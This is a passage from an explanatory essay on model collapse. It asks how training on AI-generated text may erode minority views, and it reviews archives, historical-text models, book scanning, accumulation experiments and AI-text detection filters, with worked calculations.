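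Bender and colleagues give the example of Black Lives Matter. Other researchers had found that as the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and improved their coverage of earlier cases. A copy of Wikipedia from before the movement would therefore give a different picture even of events that had already happened. Bender and colleagues add that fresh data only helps movements that get written about. News organisations tend to cover dramatic protests and ignore peaceful ones, so a new crawl can also miss a change in values.

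An archive preserves the balance of views at one date, which favours some minorities and harms others. The "value-lock" argument is persuasive about living movements, but the term wrongly suggests that older text is always worse for minorities. Bender and colleagues have in mind cases where the newer understanding is more inclusive. A small religious community whose views were common in 1990 and are unpopular now may be better represented in old text than in new, and so may the speakers of a dialect that schools have since pushed out.

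A little arithmetic shows how the effect works when a developer mixes archive text with new text. If archive text makes up a share a of the training data, a view's overall share is

a × (old share) + (1 − a) × (new share).

Suppose half of a model's training data comes from the archive and half from newer text. If a view within some community has risen from 2% to 10% since the cutoff because people changed their minds, it appears at 6% in the combined data. A view that fell from 10% to 2% because models underrepresent it in the new text, although as many people hold it as ever, also appears at 6%. Including the archive partly corrects the distortion in the second case but understates a real change in the first.

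A developer can't tell from the mixture whether people have stopped defending a custom or models have stopped mentioning it, because the text shows the same decline in both cases. Only recent writing shown to come from members of the community could settle the question, and an archive of pre-ChatGPT text has none. A larger share of archive text protects better against sharpening but also makes the model slower to reflect genuine change. Researchers have used accumulation experiments to study the separate question of how much old text a training round needs to prevent collapse.

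A partial remedy is to tell the model when each text was written. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra and colleagues (2022) put the year in front of each training passage, and their model got better at answering questions whose answers change over time, such as which team a footballer plays for. In principle, the same method could teach a model that a community held one view in 2005 and another in 2021, but it can't supply the community's view in 2026. The experiment also concerned facts, so it is unknown whether the method works for moral views.

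### Models trained only on dated text

A few groups have trained models entirely on old text, mostly as tools for historians, and the results indicate what an archive alone can support. Ranke-4B, from researchers at the University of Zurich and their collaborators, is a family of 4-billion-parameter models. The researchers collected 600 billion tokens of dated text and trained each model from scratch on 80 billion tokens from before a cutoff year between 1913 and 1946. The model with the 1913 cutoff contains no information about the First World War.

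The Ranke-4B team warns that the models repeat the racism, antisemitism and misogyny of their sources. Historians need the models to do this because they want to see how people of the time reasoned. The team also says the models don't represent public opinion, because published text over-represents educated people and dominant viewpoints. For example, a model with the 1913 cutoff can describe newspaper opinion about servants much better than servants' opinions of their employers.

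Talkie (2026), by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, is larger, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. An early version could produce information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, which showed that some later text had slipped in, probably through wrong dates and modern introductions to old books. The team also needed to turn a program that continues old documents into one that answers questions. They took much of the instruction material from old sources such as etiquette manuals and encyclopedias, but they used Anthropic's Claude to judge the answers, so a current model still influenced how the finished system responds.

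Both projects used little text by current standards. The 260 billion tokens are less than 2% of the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3. A developer who sets the cutoff at 2022 has far more material. The first version of GPT-4 learned mostly from text written before September 2021, which is good evidence that there was enough clean text at that time to build a strong model. But a model with the same cutoff today would know nothing of the last five years.

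*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, tested how well nine models from the same period reproduced American opinion. The models had learned from text that was almost entirely human. The study compared the spread of each model's answers to opinion survey questions with the answers of 60 groups in the US population. Several groups were poorly represented, including people over 65, widowed people and people who often attend religious services. OpenAI had tuned one of the models with human feedback, and more than 99% of that model's answers to the question about Joe Biden expressed approval, although Americans were divided about him.

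All of those groups are large, and there is plenty of human writing by and about most of them. Even with clean pre-training data, the models did not express these groups' views at anything like the right rate. The likely causes are post-training and sharpening, which no archive affects. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for smaller groups, even on the historical models, where it would be fairly easy. One could count how often pacifist arguments appear in the text from before 1914 and compare that with how often the model with the 1913 cutoff produces them.

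### Access to the web archives

Copying old text doesn't use it up, so the practical limit on access is permission. In *Legal Aspects of Access to Human-Generated Data and Other Essential Inputs for AI Training*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues (2024) worry that companies that gathered human text before model text spread will have an advantage newcomers can't match. They ask whether competition law and other rules could oblige those companies to share. They discuss federated learning as one possibility, in which an outsider trains a model on data that stays with its holder. A community could also use this method to allow training on its texts without giving them away, though it would need the technical means and some bargaining power.

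Access to public web archives has meanwhile been getting worse. Reddit announced in August 2025 that it would block the Wayback Machine from everything but its homepage, because AI companies had used the archive to obtain Reddit posts. Nieman Lab reported in January 2026 that The New York Times and The Guardian had also restricted the archive's crawlers. Graham describes the Wayback Machine as "collateral damage" in the fight between AI companies and publishers, according to the Open Access Tracking Project's *Wayback Machine Director* (2026). He recalls a senior researcher thanking him for material that the researcher's own organisation could no longer find in its files. The writer Mike Masnick, quoted in the same piece, thinks the publishers are overreacting.

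The publishers have a reasonable complaint, since a company that declines to pay them can take the same articles from a public archive. But blocking archives mostly hurts people who have no alternative. A large AI company can sign a contract with Reddit for its posts, whereas a historian or small organisation studying how members of a minority discussed their lives on a Reddit forum in 2026 probably can't. If the Wayback Machine has no copy, there may not be one anywhere else.

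### Buying old books

Printed books are another source of text from before ChatGPT, and AI companies have bought them in bulk. Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies*, recounts court records showing that Anthropic bought millions of books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper in an operation called Project Panama. Amazon also buys books to cut up and scan. Maiberg (2026), in *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, hid a tracking device in one of about 1,000 books that an unknown buyer had ordered through the online marketplace Biblio. The book ended up at an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees said their whole job was to cut up and scan books. Amazon told Maiberg only that it buys books through commercial channels to improve its products.

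Other reports are less certain. *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*, an article in 404 Media, described an offer by ISBNdb to supply AI developers with printed books, which it advertised as an ideal source of training data. 404 Media then reported that ISBNdb had withdrawn the offer nine days later and said it had never bought, scanned or sold a book. The Dutch bookseller in Sataua's article received a request for 3,001 titles from an organisation called 2077AI, which did not say why it wanted them. Most were academic books from 2020 and 2021, in fields such as business, engineering and medicine. The order would have added recent, clean, expert text to a corpus, but probably very little about minority customs.

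Some of the other orders seem more likely to broaden coverage. Hyland (2026), in *Destructive scanning and the ‘fair use’ doctrine*, writes that booksellers in Galway received bulk orders that included a history of Connemara, a partly Irish-speaking district in the west of Ireland. The shipment that Maiberg tracked included titles in less widely spoken languages, according to NDTV Profit's *Hidden Tracker 'Reveals' Amazon Mass-Scans, Shred Books Just To Feed AI*. Web crawls lack local histories and books in small languages, so a company that scans them can train a model on material unavailable to competitors that have only web text.

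Destroying one copy of a common textbook to scan it matters little, because other copies will survive in libraries. The loss is more serious for a parish history with a print run of 300, especially if few people can read the scan. The comparison with steel fits again here, because each scan uses up a copy. SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026) argues that American law encourages companies to destroy the books they scan. In June 2025 the judge in the Anthropic case accepted the scanning of purchased books partly because the digital copy replaced the paper one. A company that also kept the book would have two copies after paying for one, and would need a less certain legal argument. The blog's reading of the ruling is plausible, but it is only one interpretation, and cost alone would explain why companies cut the bindings.

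Booksellers' accounts suggest that some of the books destroyed for scanning might not have survived anyway. One seller told Fine Books Magazine's *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI* that 80% of the books the shop had sold to bulk buyers had been on offer for 15 or 20 years and would almost certainly have been donated or thrown away. A scan may be the only form in which the text of such a book survives. Anthropic says that none of its programmes acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books.

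What the buyer does with the scan therefore matters a lot to a minority. If the buyer gave a digital copy to a national library or to the community itself, people could still read the text, other developers might be able to train on it, and speakers could point out errors and omissions. If the scan stays inside one company, the community may only have access to its own book through a model whose output rarely or never mentions it.

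## Keeping human text in every training round: the accumulation experiments

An archive of human text offers protection only if a developer trains on it, and in recursive training the developer has to include it in every round. Suppose 200 old documents express a view that no longer appears in the latest model's output. If those documents go back into the training data, the next model has a chance to learn the view again, so the loss need not be permanent. How much of the view returns depends on how much model text is in the training data with those documents.

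### The TinyStories experiment

The case for keeping old data comes mainly from *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues. They pointed out that most earlier experiments discarded the old data in each round, whereas old pages mostly stay on the web as new ones appear.

To compare the two regimes, they pre-trained four very small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each trained model generated a new collection of the same size. The next model then started from scratch, either on the new stories alone (replace) or on everything collected so far (accumulate). Under replace, the models got worse every round at predicting held-out stories. By the eighth round, the largest model's output included the phrase "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". Under accumulate, prediction error stayed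 level or fell for every model at both sampling temperatures, 0.3 and 1.0.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained the result. So Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a version of the replace experiment in which the all-synthetic dataset grew just as fast. Those models still deteriorated, though more slowly, which suggests that keeping the original text helps beyond simply adding data.

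Their proof for linear models shows why. Call the error of the first model 1. Under replace, every round adds the same amount of fresh noise, so the error after n rounds is n. Under accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only a fraction 1/i of the data when it enters, so its noise moves the estimate by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² to the squared error. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds the error is 10 under replace and 1.55 under accumulate. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the result to a much wider class of statistical models. They also noted that the original data make up only 1/G of the total at generation G, so the bound holds even as the human share shrinks towards nothing.

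GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, so "real data" in this experiment means the first batch of training text, even though it is AI-generated. The stories are also deliberately uniform, with a small vocabulary and simple plots, so they probably have only a small tail of rare words and plots.

The same paper includes an image experiment that is more informative about rare content. The researchers trained a series of image generators on 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Under replace, the generators ended up producing essentially a single face. Under accumulate, they still produced men and women, but no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories, and their error on held-out photographs rose slowly. The researchers were describing what they saw in samples and did not count how often glasses appeared. Still, this is the pattern that matters for minorities, because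 accumulation preserved the main divisions in the data but apparently lost a less common feature.

### When the training budget is fixed

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the comparison in settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used to demonstrate collapse. In one of these, fine-tuning (a form of post-training), they trained Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 instruction examples per round. Replacing earlier data again led to collapse, while accumulating it did not.

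In the simplest setting, fitting a bell curve to numbers, the expected variance under accumulation settles at sin(x)/x times its original value, where x = π/√n and n is the number of data points per round. The loss is 1.6% when n = 100 and 16% when n = 10. Accumulation stops the decline, but a small first sample, like that of a group with little text, loses much more variance before the decline stops.

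Accumulation also takes more compute every round, because each model trains on a larger collection than the last. Kazdan and colleagues tested a compromise that keeps all the data but trains each model on a random selection of fixed size. Error rose faster than under full accumulation and usually levelled off at a higher value, but it rose more slowly than when new data replaced old.

For a small community, that compromise can undo much of the benefit of keeping its texts. If every round adds a batch as large as the first, human documents make up a tenth of the pool by the tenth round, and a selection the size of one batch has a one in ten chance of including each of them. If only two documents defend an unusual version of a mourning custom, the chance that neither is selected is 0.9², or 81%. In that case the model is trained on neither, even though both are still stored.

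Adding a small amount of synthetic data made the models better at predicting real text when real data were scarce, but adding any amount made them worse when real data were plentiful. A developer with very little Welsh or Quechua text may therefore have a good reason to add model-generated text. However, the improvement is in average prediction and could come entirely from better grammar.

### Weighting human text more heavily

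A developer who can tell human text from AI text can also give each human document more weight in training. In *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, He, Xu and Cheng (2025) worked out the best weights for when the old data are no longer available, for instance because people have used privacy law to limit how long a company may keep them. Each training round then combines newly collected human data with the latest model's output.

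When there are equal amounts of both, the best weight for the human data is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The simplest case, estimating an average, shows where this comes from. Let w be the weight on the new human data, and let V be the long-run error, measured so that using the new human data alone gives 1. Each round's error then consists of noise in the human data, noise in the model's output, and whatever error the previous model passed on:

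V = w² + (1 − w)²(V + 1).

Solving for V gives 0.667 at equal weights and 0.618 at the best weight. Both are below 1, so model text helps here. It carries information from earlier human batches that the developer no longer has.

He and colleagues also show that pooling human and synthetic data without weights is never optimal and can be arbitrarily inefficient when synthetic data dominate. This is useful advice for anyone with a small amount of verified human text. Applying it requires knowing which text is human, and the researchers point to watermarks and detectors for that. Their calculation also assumes that a model's output is a fair sample of what the model has learned, which is not true of output generated at a low temperature.

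### One real data point

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) has the most optimistic result. It shows that adding a single data point from outside the loop in each round can be enough to prevent collapse, even if the number of model-generated points is infinitely larger. ICTP, the physics institute where Marsili works, lists a 2026 version in *Physical Review Letters* with Di Sarra as an additional author.

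The result holds for exponential families, a class of statistical models that learn only a fixed list of averages from their data. A simple example is a model that learns only the share of texts that express a given view. If the model is trained only on its own output, that share drifts randomly, as described earlier, and the drift can end only at 0% or 100%.

One outside data point pulls the share back a little every round. With M model-written texts, the size of this pull is about 1/M. The variance that each round of sampling adds is also proportional to 1/M, so a larger M weakens both equally and the pull still matters however large M is.

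King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), the press release for the study, states that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases". In the preprint, Jangjoo and colleagues are more careful, saying that the effect of outside data depends on the details of the model and the source of the data. Large language models are not exponential families, and the researchers acknowledge that these models operate in a very different regime from the one they analyse. The press release mentions some evidence for restricted Boltzmann machines, an older and simpler type of neural network, and leaves tests on larger networks for later.

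Even for the models the theorem covers, avoiding collapse is a low standard. The researchers derived a formula for the long-run distribution of the model's parameters, which can be applied to a view expressed in 10% of human texts. If one randomly chosen human text enters each round, the model's share for that view averages 10% over time, but it is below 1% almost half of the time and far too high at other times. With 50 human texts per round, the share usually stays between about 5% and 16%.

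The gap between "no collapse" and real diversity is even wider when a question has many possible answers. If people give 10,000 equally common answers to a question, two random people agree once in 10,000 times. With one human text per round, the same formula implies that two random outputs from the model match about a third of the time, even though the model hasn't collapsed by the theorem's definition.

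However, this process is very slow. In the simulations, the number of rounds before collapse grew in proportion to the number of samples per round. With a million texts on a subject, random wandering would need something like a million rounds to cause collapse, and developers have trained perhaps a dozen generations of large language models so far. Where samples are small enough for chance to matter, preventing collapse requires an adequate number of human texts, not just one.

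*Model non-collapse* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for lists of options with fixed probabilities. Collapse, in every accepted sense, can be avoided as long as the chance of drawing a real sample in each batch does not fade to zero. That chance does fade when AI text accumulates alongside a fixed archive of human text, so people have to keep adding human text to meet this condition.

### What accumulation requires

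*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) examines when accumulation works. Its positive result is that, if the models satisfy certain conditions, every model in the series stays close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero, as long as the number of samples per round grows slightly with the number of rounds. The conditions on the models are technical but fairly ordinary: small changes in a model's parameters must change its probabilities smoothly, different parameters must produce noticeably different data, and an outcome that is possible under one parameter setting must be possible under all of them.

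They also proved that accumulation can fail without such conditions. They constructed families of distributions for which the first model is excellent but the second, with a probability that doesn't shrink, is badly wrong, even though its training set still contains all the original data. This refutes the general claim that keeping the original data is sufficient by itself. However, these families are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately, so the counterexamples aren't predictions about language models.

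The assumption that matters more for minority views is that each model in this analysis generates data by sampling from its unmodified probabilities. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover text generated with nucleus sampling or at a low temperature, which includes a lot of the text that ends up on the web.

*Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob and colleagues, seems to directly contradict the accumulation results. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises it, synthetic data can stop a model from improving even if they make up only 0.1% of the training set. The effect tends to be worse in larger models, up to the size at which a model can fit its training data exactly.

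The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit over many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it keeps falling as a developer adds data. Error can stay bounded over many rounds and still settle at a level that more data can't reduce. Barzilai and Shamir also point out that the setting Dohmatob and colleagues study has no rounds. A linear model trains once on a mixture in which some of the labels come from a flawed source, and because the flaw is systematic, collecting more of the same mixture doesn't remove it.

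That is a reasonable description of sharpened text, which errs in the same direction every time. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, found something similar for training on synthetic data alone. Models can avoid collapse if each round's sample is sufficiently larger than the last, and the samples must grow even faster if the estimates are biased.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied a step before training in some fields, in which a program selects the few variables worth using from thousands of candidates. If models supplied the labels, the program can rank a relevant variable too low and discard it, so no later model can use it. Accumulating data solves this only if the relevant variables still rank above the irrelevant ones in the pooled data. A larger sample makes the estimated ranking more precise,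 but it can't correct a ranking that is already reversed in that data.

Seddik and colleagues use the strictest standard, which is that later models must stay close to the first one. In their model of language, guaranteeing this requires exponentially less synthetic data than real data, a ratio that nobody training on the current web can come close to.

### What happens to a 10% view

None of these results directly shows what share of the model's output will still express a minority's view, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea.

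Let h be the share of human text in each round's training data, and let p(human) be the share of human text that expresses the view. The rest of the data comes from the latest model, which sharpens what it has learned. At temperature 0.8, a model that has learned a share p writes the share

f(p) = p^1.25 / (p^1.25 + (1 − p)^1.25).

The share in the next round's training data is then

p(next) = h × p(human) + (1 − h) × f(p).

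Start with a 10% view and let h be one half. The model turns 10% into 6.0%, and the average of 10% and 6.0% is 8.0%. The next rounds give 7.3% and 7.0%, and the share settles near 6.8%. The human text pulls the share up in each round by as much as sharpening pulls it down. With less human text, the balance is lower:

| Share in human text | Human text is one half | One tenth | One hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
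| 30% | 25% | 5.5% | 0.40% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.58% | 0.12% | 0.011% |

The view does not disappear in any cell. If collapse means complete loss, human text prevented it every time, even where a view that one person in ten holds appears in only about one document in 800. In the last column, human documents contribute 0.1 percentage points of the 0.12%, and the model contributes the small remainder.

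At temperature 1, with no sharpening, the same formula gives a long-run share of exactly 10% for any h above zero. This explains much of the disagreement between the optimistic theorems and the worries about minorities. A modest number of human texts is enough to counter random drift, but countering sharpening depends on their share of the training data, and a modest share is not enough. Marchi and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, proved the extreme case, in which a model that keeps training on its own low-temperature output almost always ends up with one dominant answer.

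Like the earlier table on sharpening, this one is an illustration, not a forecast. The formula assumes that all model text in each round comes from the latest model at one setting. Under accumulation, older batches stay in the pool, and the early ones are closer to the original human text. If each round adds an equal batch at temperature 0.8, a view that starts at 10% is still at 3.9% in the tenth model's training data, compared with 1.5% in the table. Human text is a tenth of the pool by then. The view keeps falling, to about 1% for the hundredth model, because the fixed human archive becomes an ever smaller part of the pool.

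The TinyStories experiment suggests that the formula may be too pessimistic. A temperature of 0.3 sharpens the distribution far more than 0.8, but even at 0.3 the accumulating models did not get worse at predicting the original stories. However, they also trained for more steps in each round, which alone could have improved such small models enough to hide a loss in the tail. Settling this would require repeating the experiment with a known minority view in the first batch and counting how often each model expresses it, which would take fairly little compute.

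The web as a whole is currently much less contaminated than most of the cases in the table. If 24% of the training text came from models, close to the share of pages that Visokay and colleagues found to contain any model text, a 10% view would settle at 8.8%. But h can differ greatly between subjects. For a community's mourning customs, the relevant h is the human share of the text about those customs, which could be one tenth even if three quarters of the whole corpus is human.

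Giving human documents more weight raises h directly. If a tenth of the text on a subject is human and the developer counts each human document nine times, human text has half of the total weight, and the 10% view settles at 6.8% instead of 1.5%. In practice, this may work less well with only a handful of human documents, since a model trained repeatedly on the same few texts may start to memorise them.

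### Plentiful and scarce data

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the loss of tails is a real threat, but argue that catastrophic collapse comes mostly from unrealistic experimental setups, above all from deleting the old data in each round. The experiments described so far support this argument. Developers can keep Wikipedia in their training data when they add chatbot output, and when researchers kept the original data, their language models continued to write sensibly.

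Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, accept much of this. They agree that runaway error is often an artefact of the replace regime, and say models are likely to become narrow rather than write gibberish. But they object that the reassuring results rest on the assumption that real data is plentiful. They have in mind communities that have little text online, or lack the money and computing power to collect data and train models themselves, and often both.

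Part of their argument is that generated content more easily overwhelms a small body of real text, which is the earlier point about h. Ten thousand machine-written pages would barely change the human share of English text about football, but in a language with five thousand human-written pages they would cut it to a third.

Jarvis and colleagues use a theoretical model from Dohmatob's group to compare two developers who want to reduce their error tenfold. The first has clean data and must go from 1,000 examples to 10,000. The second has 10% synthetic data and needs 100,000. The researchers note that this may be too pessimistic. They also cite an estimate that paying for a training set at conservative wages would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. A community that can't afford more human text will be tempted to use model text instead, and may then contaminate the little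 human text it has.

Kazdan and colleagues found that a little synthetic text improved average prediction when real text was scarce, which is evidence against this last step. Both could be right. Synthetic text might make a model for a small language more fluent but less likely to express views that few speakers hold, and a test of average error would show only the gain in fluency.

Jarvis and colleagues make a good case that small communities are more exposed, but they argue mostly from other people's results. Their own experimental evidence is preliminary and comes from GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. They acknowledge that real conditions may be better than small experiments and theory suggest. For now, the dispute is about which conditions are typical. Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about the main body of English text, but nobody should extend that conclusion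 to a language or community with a few thousand pages, as Jarvis and colleagues probably rightly argue.

### Predicting the loss of rare content

A developer who wanted to protect a small group would need to know how much human text is enough in a particular case. Finding out by running many full series of models takes a lot of compute. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, by Zhang, Du and Luhan, presents a method that takes less.

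In their setup, each model trains on 128 examples. A fixed number are real and newly drawn, and the previous model wrote the rest. A category that makes up 5% of the data therefore has about six examples. The researchers ask how likely it is that, after six rounds, the model's output of typical members of the category is below half its original level.

The number of rare examples that end up in a training set is random, and they can calculate its probabilities exactly. To measure how that number affects what a given type of model produces, they train many separate models for a single round each, with different numbers of rare examples, and record how much of the rare category each one reproduces. By applying the calculated probabilities and these measurements round after round, they forecast the probability of every possible count after each of six rounds. They fixed their forecasts before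 running any complete series to check them.

For nine of the ten types of model tested on simple two-dimensional data, the predicted risk was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, it was off by 16 points because that model's behaviour changed from round to round, which breaks the assumption that one round is representative of the next. A short trial over several rounds can reveal this problem in advance.

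The most useful result for minorities comes from their test on small pictures of clothing, in which bags were the rare category and they altered some of the generated examples before reusing them. After six rounds, the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, even though an automatic classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags. More of the images it labelled as bags were now borderline cases.

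A count of documents could mislead a developer in the same way. A model might mention a community's mourning customs as often as ever, while its accounts increasingly resemble the majority's customs with a few local names added. Searching the output for the community's name would not reveal the change. To apply the method to moral views, researchers would need a way to recognise the core of a view in a text, probably with help from people who hold it. They would also need to check whether language models behave consistently enough from one round to the next for the forecast to hold.

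## Filtering with an AI-text detector: the 2025 resampling experiment and its successors

Giving human documents extra weight works only if a developer knows which documents are human, and web pages rarely carry a label. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on finding model text in unlabelled corpora, most remedies for collapse assume that the developer has labels, controls the training loop, or knows which model wrote the synthetic text.

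In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) used a detector's estimates in place of labels identifying which text was human-written. Unlike an archive with a cutoff date, this method lets a developer keep adding new human writing. How much of that writing is kept depends on the detector's errors and on how the developer uses its scores.

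### How a detector scores a text

Some detectors compute statistics, such as how predictable each word is to a language model, because models tend to write predictable words. Others are classifiers, usually small language models trained on labelled examples to tell human text from machine text. A classifier scores each text from 0 to 1 to estimate the probability that a model wrote it.

Drayson and colleagues considered only classifiers with fewer than 200 million parameters, because a filter has to process the whole corpus. They trained three on MAGE, a public collection of about 154,000 human-written texts and 294,000 texts generated by 27 language models, and chose ModernBERT, which did best on unfamiliar material.

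ModernBERT was right 94.8% of the time on new texts from the same collection as its training data. Its accuracy was 86.1% on a harder test, which had four new kinds of writing and machine text from GPT-4, a model that had not contributed to the training data. On the harder test, it would give a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one 94% of the time.

A detector with 86% accuracy would remove many human documents from a web corpus. Suppose it is wrong about 13.9% of both human and machine text, and a developer deletes everything it flags from 1,000 documents, 240 of them written by models. The developer would delete about 207 machine-written documents and 106 human ones. Model text would fall from 24% of the corpus to 5%, but one in seven human documents would be lost.

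Error rates also vary a lot between detectors and between kinds of text. The main detector that Visokay and colleagues used made far more mistakes on old mixed-language pages than on English ones, while the commercial detector they used made almost none.

### From scores to training data

Instead of deleting texts above some score, Drayson and colleagues used the scores to decide how often each text should enter the training set. If q is a text's score, its weight is

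(1 − q)^b,

divided by the sum of all the weights. They then drew texts at random according to these weights, putting each one back after drawing it, until they had 1.5 times as many as the pool contained. No text could enter more than ten times. The next model trained on the result.

The exponent b corrects for a bias in the detector. Because 71% of its training texts were machine-written, the detector gave human texts scores that were too high. It classified best when only scores above 0.87 counted as machine-written. For that threshold, the published formula gives an exponent of about 7.5.

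With such a large exponent, a text that scores 0.1 is 84 times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0.5, compared with 1.8 times without the exponent. A score of 0.5 is well on the human side of the threshold, so the method excludes human texts that the detector is unsure about almost as effectively as deleting them would.

The formula from the accumulation experiments shows how much depends on whether the filter treats all views alike. With half human text and no filter, a view expressed in 10% of human texts settled at 6.8%. A filter that raised the human share to 95% and treated all views alike would lift it to 9.8%. But if texts expressing the view scored 0.3 and other human texts scored 0.1, the filter would draw the first group about a seventh as often. The view would then fall to 1.6% of the human text in the training set, and the community would be better off without a filter.

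### Ten generations with GPT-2 and SmolLM2

Drayson and colleagues ran the experiments on GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). They cut English Wikipedia articles into 512-token passages and had the model write the second half of each from the first. For every generation, they fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on the new data, so errors could pass from one generation to the next only through the text.

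They first trained on model text alone, to compare decoding strategies, the rules for picking each next word. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word, top-k sampling chooses among the 50 most likely, and pure sampling draws from the model's unmodified probabilities. The table gives the results after nine rounds. Lower perplexity means better prediction of real Wikipedia text. The diversity score, which is 88.8 for human text, falls as a text repeats its own phrases.

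| Decoding | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 diversity | SmolLM2 perplexity | SmolLM2 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, all strategies | 29.3 | varies | 13.4 | varies |
| Greedy | 82.7 | 0.7 | 90.2 | 3.0 |
| Beam search | 78.1 | 10.9 | 88.9 | 2.9 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 44.6 | 25.1 | 23.7 | 24.4 |
| Top-k | 48.4 | 70.2 | 19.0 | 57.4 |
| Nucleus | 49.0 | 86.7 | 21.8 | 47.4 |
| Pure sampling | 58.6 | 99.8 | 14.8 | 91.6 |

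Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 sharpens a model's distribution only mildly, but it cut the diversity of both models' output by about 70%. Pure sampling, which doesn't sharpen the distribution at all, barely degraded SmolLM2, but it made GPT-2's output more varied and less coherent until it hardly resembled human writing. A high diversity score can therefore come from mistakes in the tail of a model's distribution.

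Drayson and colleagues then tested the detector on pools that mixed human and model text. In one pool the two were equal. In another, a third of the text was human and the rest came from the latest model. The last also had one third human text, but half of its model text came from earlier generations. These are the results for that pool after nine rounds, first for models that trained on everything and then for models that trained on the resampled texts:

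| Model and decoding | Perplexity, everything | Perplexity, resampled | Diversity, everything | Diversity, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, top-k | 31.3 | 29.5 | 84.4 | 86.4 |
| GPT-2, pure sampling | 31.8 | 29.7 | 97.5 | 96.5 |
| SmolLM2, top-k | 14.0 | 13.5 | 76.2 | 81.9 |
| SmolLM2, temperature 0.9 | 14.0 | 13.6 | 71.2 | 79.6 |

Resampling lowered perplexity in every setting, mostly by 1.5% to 7.4%, with one outlier of 26% in a GPT-2 run. Diversity rose most where sharpening had done the most damage, by 11% to 20% for SmolLM2 at a temperature of 0.9. But in two of the three pools, the filter also made that model's output less similar to human text overall.

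### Better than human text alone

Most surprisingly, when the data was half human and half synthetic, both models did better with resampling than with training on the human half alone, which is what a perfect detector would have selected. Drayson and colleagues conclude that synthetic text is useful if developers choose it well and keep a high proportion of human text.

This is plausible because both models had been trained on much larger collections of text before the experiment, so their continuations could contain useful information that a small set of Wikipedia passages lacked. Kazdan and colleagues likewise found that a little synthetic text helps when real text is scarce.

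But the filtered models may simply have trained for longer. The pool holds N human and N machine-written passages, so drawing 1.5 times that total gives 3N. If nearly all the draws were human, the model trained on each human passage about three times. All runs made one pass over their training set, so the human-only model probably trained on each passage once. Drayson and colleagues don't report a human-only run with the same number of training examples, which would show how much the synthetic text contributed.

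Even if the synthetic text did help, the result weakens the case for excluding all machine text only when the goal is good average prediction. The detector lets through the machine text that looks most human, regardless of its content. A fluent machine-written essay that repeats the majority's view of inheritance could improve the model's perplexity while making the village's view rarer.

### New models, short texts and edited texts

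Detection became easier over the course of this experiment because text from the deteriorating models became less like human writing. A developer who filters the web in 2026 has to detect text from much better models, many of them newer than the detector's training data. The drop from 94.8% to 86.1% came from changing the kinds of writing and adding one unfamiliar model, first released in 2023. A developer can check for false positives on pages from before ChatGPT, but checking for missed machine text requires fresh samples from every new model people use.

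Short texts are also difficult, because they contain less evidence. If each word adds a little independent evidence, the gap between human and machine scores, relative to the noise, grows with the square root of the length. A detector that is right 95% of the time on 400 words would then be right only about 66% of the time on 25 words. Real words aren't independent, so these numbers are only illustrative. Many communities discuss their customs mostly in short comments, and a developer filtering those comments would have to discard a lot of human text or accept a lot of machine text.

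A more accurate detector can't settle how to filter edited text, because people disagree about whether it counts as human-written. A detector that flags any trace of a model discards the village woman's account of inheritance, while one that allows editing may also keep a page that a model wrote almost entirely from a one-line request.

### Keeping text that surprises the model

Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Surprise*, avoid the question of authorship. They suggest that collapse happens when a model trains on text it could already predict, whoever wrote it, and they keep the text it predicts worst. Their score is ordinary perplexity, measured with the current model, which they called "surplexity" in the preprint. The journal version that Gambetta and colleagues published in July 2026 uses the usual name. For a text of m tokens, where q₁ to qₘ are the probabilities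 the model gave to each token in turn, it is

exp(−(log q₁ + … + log qₘ) / m).

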